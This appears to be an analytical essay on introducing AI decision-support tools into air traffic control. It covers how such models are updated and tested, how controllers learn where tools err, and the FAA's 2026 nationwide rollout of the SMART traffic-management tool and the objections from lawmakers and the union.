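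Learning from a controller's responses can also exaggerate her habits. Suppose that without advice she turns aircraft right in 60% of conflicts and left in 40%. A personal model learns this and always recommends a right turn. When she would have turned left, she accepts the advice 57% of the time, roughly the rate at which MUFASA's controllers accepted colleagues' solutions. That adds 23 right turns in every 100 conflicts:

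60 + (0.57 × 40) ≈ 83

In the new log, she chooses a right turn 83% of the time. A model trained on it will predict a strong preference for right turns, even though her unaided choices have not changed. If she gets used to turning right, as people may after following a system for long enough, her unaided choices will become more like those in the log, and left turns will become even rarer.

The same process could entrench a habit that reduces safety, such as resolving conflicts late, because the log would contain no evidence that acting earlier would have been better.

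A provider can break this circle by regularly recording what controllers do without advice. The manual sessions that keep their skills fresh could provide these recordings, if controllers agree to be recorded. Developers also need a standard that does not come from the controller's own behaviour, such as simulated separation under bad wind or an instructor's view of the technique, because without one they can measure only whether the system has become more like its users.

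### How a change reaches the control room

The learning models described above used data from simulators, and none retrained itself on overrides from live traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* states that today's operational tools flag conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve conflicts, which would leave controllers with no such advice to override. The nearest system it names is EUROCONTROL's ARGOS, a prototype based on hand-written methods that was not yet in operation. Providers may still use controllers' responses to adjust other tools, such as conflict probes or arrival sequencing tools.

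A system that changed itself during a shift would be very hard to approve. The survey points out that if a system keeps adapting to a controller, someone has to keep verifying that it has not learned anything undesirable. EASA's 2024 concept paper avoids the problem by covering only models that stay frozen after approval. A more practical arrangement is to collect feedback continuously but change the system only in tested versions:

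1. The system records each advisory with the traffic at that moment, the controller's response, the time and, where possible, her reason.
2. Developers and experienced controllers review the records and remove cases that would teach the wrong lesson, such as good advice that came late.
3. The developers retrain a copy of the model offline, while controllers go on using the old version.
4. They run both versions through the same library of past and invented conflicts. This is a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.
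5. The provider assesses the safety of the change and obtains whatever approval it needs.
6. Controllers learn what has changed and practise with the new version before it goes live.

A new version that passes every regression test may still make dangerous recommendations. If it handles 3,000 test conflicts without one, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a centre whose tool gave 200 advisories a day could expect a dangerous one every five days. This estimate holds only if the test conflicts resemble real traffic. Developers should also keep some of the tests hidden and replace them from time to time, or they will end up tuning the model to the test library.

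If each controller had a personal model, a centre with 300 controllers and four updates a year would have 1,200 versions to test annually. The survey suggests training a model on a group and then fine-tuning it for each person, which reduces the data needed but not the number of versions. One shared model with an adjustable separation, as the MAHALO researchers proposed, would be much easier to approve, because the provider could test the whole range of settings once for each update.

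The EU's rules on changes to a "functional system" cover people and procedures as well as equipment, so a new version of the model should not go into service as a routine software update if it changes how controllers need to work. Suppose the old version often misjudged climbing aircraft, and controllers learned to check its advice about climbs. The new version gets climbs right but sometimes misjudges turns. It may make fewer errors overall and still be more dangerous in its first weeks, because controllers are still checking its advice about climbs instead of turns. Telling them that the system is "improved" would make this worse. They need to know which errors have become rarer and which more common, with examples they can try in the simulator.

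## Whether controllers accept AI tools in working control rooms

Controllers usually volunteer for simulations and stop using the tool when the simulation ends. In a working control room, the provider chooses the tools and controllers use them every shift. Procter and Rouncefield write that nobody could manage today's traffic without decision-support software. Controllers can hardly refuse such a tool outright, so their acceptance shows in smaller choices, such as which of its warnings they act on and which they check first.

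### Learning where a tool goes wrong

For their 2025 ethnographic paper, Procter and Rouncefield observed ordinary work in two UK operations rooms and simulator sessions for trainees, and set no tasks of their own. They also talked about the work with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, for an hour on average.

An earlier team studied UK controllers in the same way and published its work in 1992. Controllers then relied mainly on radar and paper flight strips. Trust in technology did not come up as a significant issue in that study or in a study of American controllers from 1998 to 2003. iTEC, a current UK system, combines a radar display with conflict detection. Unlike paper strips, it makes predictions, and controllers regularly have to decide whether to trust them.

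Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" to describe how controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others and keep revising which situations those are. Controllers learn when to trust the tool from being caught out, from colleagues and from knowing how it works. When in doubt, they compare its output with their other displays. Once they know a weakness, they can work around it, for example by keeping a closer eye on the kind of flight the tool handles badly.

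Knowing this can save her a lot of checking. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 wrong, which would match one controller's estimate that a tool was 90% "spot on". The table shows two made-up examples of how those errors could be distributed.

| Aircraft | Predictions | Wrong, if errors cluster | Wrong, if errors are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing or descending | 250 | 85 | 25 |
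| Level | 750 | 15 | 75 |

A controller who double-checks only the climbing and descending aircraft reviews a quarter of the predictions. She checks 85 of the 100 wrong predictions if the tool's errors cluster among those aircraft, but only 25 if the errors are spread evenly. Both tools are 90% accurate, so she could not tell from a supplier's accuracy figure which one she had. An update that changed where the errors occur would also make her knowledge of the tool out of date, even if it added no new errors overall.

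Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools can be useful without being perfectly trustworthy if controllers can recognise the tools' weaknesses. This seems right for the tools they saw, but less certain for machine learning, whose mistakes may not follow a pattern people can recognise.

Controllers could also describe only the mistakes they caught, so the interviews wouldn't reveal a kind of conflict that a tool regularly missed if no controller had noticed. The study of 12 controllers is good evidence that these practices exist, but it can't show how common they are or how often they fail. The researchers work within Project Bluebird, which is building AI agents to control air traffic, so they are not entirely outsiders.

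### Fitting into a watch

UK controllers work in watches, which are teams of controllers, supervisors, assistants and engineers who share a shift pattern and look after a group of sectors. Members of a watch swap tips about their tools and copy levels and shortcuts they see others use. One controller called this "a constant evolution of your technique". Another said that different watches had always interpreted information and used equipment in slightly different ways.

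Each watch that receives an AI tool will probably work out its own way of using it, so a successful trial with one watch might reveal little about the next. Controllers sharing tips can also spread a bad habit, for instance if a respected controller tells everyone that a certain alert is never worth checking.

On the other hand, a watch of controllers finds a tool's weak points much faster than one person can. Suppose a fault appears once in 200 hours of controlling. A controller who works 80 hours a month would see it every two and a half months, while 20 controllers together would see it about eight times a month. If they talk to each other about it, they will all know within weeks.

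An agent that ran a sector would have to fit in with the people in the control room as well as with their equipment. Controllers have some trust in a colleague they have just met because they trust the training and validation behind the licence. Agents have no equivalent yet, although the Bluebird assessment, in which instructors grade agents as trainees, might become one.

After that, trust depends on working together. The unspoken agreements and shortcuts that controllers use with colleagues they know well also get aircraft through the sector faster and on less fuel. If neighbouring controllers always treated an AI agent as a newcomer and spelled everything out, aircraft could lose time at every sector boundary, even if the agent chose excellent routes within its own sector.

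An AI agent would also annoy the controller of the neighbouring sector if it requested a new coordination every time its plan changed, however busy that controller was.

Besides the displays and training described earlier, Procter and Rouncefield recommend monitoring an agent after it enters service. These proposals are sensible, but they come from watching people use conventional tools.

### What controllers say and what they do

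*Tipping Point* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2012) places the limit of what controllers will accept at the point where decision-making leaves the controller. A tool that informs or recommends would therefore be acceptable, while one that acts unless the controller vetoes it would be at or beyond the limit. IFATCA's policy sets much the same limit.

Controllers' behaviour in experiments doesn't follow their attitudes very closely. MUFASA's controllers responded the same way to advisories that needed their consent and to those that took effect unless vetoed, though this was a weak test of the time limit because they rarely let it run out. In one of Trapsilawati's experiments, participants trusted an unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much.

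The UK interviews support this, since the controller who complained of spurious warnings had learned to filter them out instead of giving up on the tool. Attitudes also change with use, as they did for the controller who was nervous of conflict alert at first.

A survey taken before a tool arrives is therefore probably a poor guide to how controllers will use it, though it may better predict how hard the tool will be to introduce. To test this, a provider could survey controllers beforehand and then compare each person's answers with records of what they did. Those records would have to show which advice the controller ignored and what they worked around, because almost everyone "uses" a function built into the radar screen.

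### SMART, a tool for traffic managers

In the United States, an AI tool is already in service nationwide, though controllers do not use it to separate aircraft. The FAA calls it SMART, for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. Phillip Buckendorf, head of the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, says it is for traffic managers and "is not about automating air traffic control," according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

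SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It predicts where congestion will build up and recommends different departure times or routes, such as one around a storm. Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive AI and machine learning rather than the generative AI behind chatbots. The company had already sold similar software to airlines for their flight dispatchers.

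According to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026), an FAA adviser said on 16 June 2026 that the SMART software was on track for deployment in September, although the agency had not announced a supplier and still had to define key functions. He promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above.

The same month, the government awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The contract covers both SMART and a replacement for the FAA's ageing system for managing traffic flow, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. SMART is an addition to that larger system, but news reports often give the full contract value as the price of SMART.

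Limited use of SMART began on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the launch audience, "We slow roll this", and suggested that passengers might not notice much by Christmas (FedScoop, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 of its en-route centres (AVweb, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

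That was day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period. On 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said airlines and others had asked to try it on routes outside the capital region, but the FAA extended it nationwide before it had finished validating it.

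### Who can turn a recommendation down

FAA specialists in Washington first look at a recommendation, then forward it to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends it to the facilities concerned, where local management decides whether to go ahead. The airline can then decline it too, Hurt (2026) reports in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*.

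Hurt writes that local controllers make the choice at the facility, but the FAA, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, says "local leadership" can accept or pass. It is unclear from the FAA's wording whether the controller who will receive the extra flights has any say.

A controller has good reason to care how well SMART forecasts traffic, even though it gives her no instructions for separating aircraft. Suppose she is handling 12 aircraft and a reroute around a storm brings her four more. Her aircraft have increased by a third, but the pairs she might need to consider have increased by more than 80%, from 66 to 120, although most of those pairs will never come near each other. With a good forecast, SMART will send traffic away from sectors that are already full, but with a bad one, the controller has to handle the extra aircraft.

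Several people who can each reject a reroute offer less protection if they rely on the same information. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a reroute would overload a sector. If they check independently, one such reroute in eight gets past all of them. If they all rely on the same SMART forecast, and it doesn't show the overload, they may all approve the reroute. Local managers are probably the best check, because they know things about their sectors and staff that a national forecast could miss.

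### What 50 acceptances out of 58 can show

Delta told Hurt that facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86%), apparently on 4 November. This can't usefully be compared with the lower rate at which MUFASA's controllers accepted even their own solutions, because a manager who approves a detour has far more time and much less at stake than a controller with 15 seconds to answer.

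The figure covers one region, seemingly on one day of bad weather, and comes from an airline that helped develop the tool. It also doesn't show how many of the 58 reroutes were good. If all of them were good, the facilities rejected eight good reroutes. If ten were poor, the facilities accepted at least two poor ones. The managers' reasons for the eight rejections would be more informative about SMART than the 50 acceptances are.

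Delta also said that 29 of its flights took SMART's reroutes in Atlanta that day. The FAA counted 180 rerouted flights from 21 September to 10 November, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying saved in all. The numbers may be small because the tool helps mostly in storms. The agency's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told Hurt that one reroute had saved an hour.

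An average saving depends on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its old route. It also does not measure how the reroutes affected the sectors that received them. Neither the FAA's figures nor Delta's include an error rate.

Guy praised SMART, saying that the older system would often rule out a route that SMART, with better weather information, shows to be open. Taking that route saves the flight time if SMART is right, but if it's wrong, the flight may meet the storm and need a new route from a controller who is already busy rerouting other flights.

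Bedford's main example was a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find ways around the storm. The FAA could test that claim by running SMART on the data available beforehand and checking what it recommends.

### The union and the lawmakers

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. In that statement, NATCA did not call SMART unsafe or rule out that the FAA had consulted individual employees.

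NATCA, which had no part in SMART, represents traffic management coordinators and specialists as well as controllers, according to a press release from the Aviation Innovation Coalition. SMART is meant for the work these coordinators and specialists do, so the union's complaint is relevant even though controllers are not the users.

The FAA evidently worked with airlines on the tool while the controllers' union was not involved. Delta's chief executive said the company was "actively engaged in the development process", and the heads of American and Southwest pointed to their own work with the FAA, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Airlines do have a stake in the tool, since they have to accept the reroutes and pay for the fuel.

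The accounts conflict on training. Congressman Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, said he had learned that controllers were neither consulted on the design nor trained before the launch, according to *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* on the progressive news site Common Dreams. A letter from more than two dozen lawmakers, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, cited several unnamed sources who said frontline staff had heard about the launch days ahead or not at all. Officials told NewsNation that phased testing and employee training had come before the national expansion.

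Both accounts could be true, because training between September and November would have come too late for people who began in September. "Employees" might also mean the staff of the new 24-hour SMART operations center rather than the people at each facility.

In the October letter, lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until the agency had explained its safety testing. They also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Responsibility would be hard to assign afterwards because so many people approve each reroute. Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*).

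Some of the objections were misplaced. A second letter, which called for an investigation by Congress's audit office, included the concern that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is a known fault of generative AI but is less likely in a forecasting tool. An ordinary bad forecast is the more realistic danger, and the letter's question about whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability addressed that better.

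On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again about the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The agency declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The reports are unproven, but staff who fear retaliation are less likely to point out a tool's mistakes.

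The letter also mentioned a failure on 13 November that stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours, three days after SMART's expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as the cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). Bedford blamed a contractor's attempt to install communications equipment on a faulty fibre-optic line, which set off a flood of signals on a backup line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The lawmakers' related question about what traffic managers would do if SMART itself failed is still fair.

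At the December hearing, a congressman asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown SMART was ready to expand. Bedford said the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, said that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, the unions should be confirming it, and "we are hearing the opposite". Bedford was the only witness listed for the hearing, *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)*, so the subcommittee could not ask a controller or a traffic manager about this that day.

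### What speed saved, and what consultation would have cost

There is a reasonable case for buying a tool like SMART centrally. A storm over Virginia affects flights from Boston to Miami, so facilities that each chose and adapted their own tool would miss much of the benefit. Controllers also learn a tool's weak points mainly by using it, and consultation cannot replace that experience. SMART is fairly safe to learn on because people review its recommendations and controllers still separate the aircraft.

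Consulting users early need not take long. CODA's three workshops lasted seven hours in total, and two experts in the last one were enough to show that a 5-second veto window was too short. A HAIKU team usually needed a full day to go through Kirwan's requirements. Preparing the sessions and acting on the results takes longer, and a handful of people cannot represent the staff of 22 centres, who may use a tool differently at each one. Still, a few weeks of consultation would have been a small part of a 12-year contract.

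Traffic managers should have been consulted first about SMART, followed by controllers in the sectors likely to receive rerouted flights. They could have said what staff at a facility need to see before accepting a reroute, and how much warning a controller needs. They might also have explained why they would reject one. The FAA now has to learn those reasons from rejections like the eight in Atlanta.

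The FAA would also have lost little by finishing the 90 days before expanding. If national use brings ten times as many reroutes as the first 50 days did, or 36 a day instead of 3.6, waiting another 40 days would have meant about 1,300 fewer reroutes. At the FAA's own average, those would have saved some 216 hours of flying time. Airlines would have noticed the difference, particularly in a stormy month. But the FAA could then have shown the other centres which recommendations people in the first regions declined, why, and what happened in the sectors that took the extra traffic.
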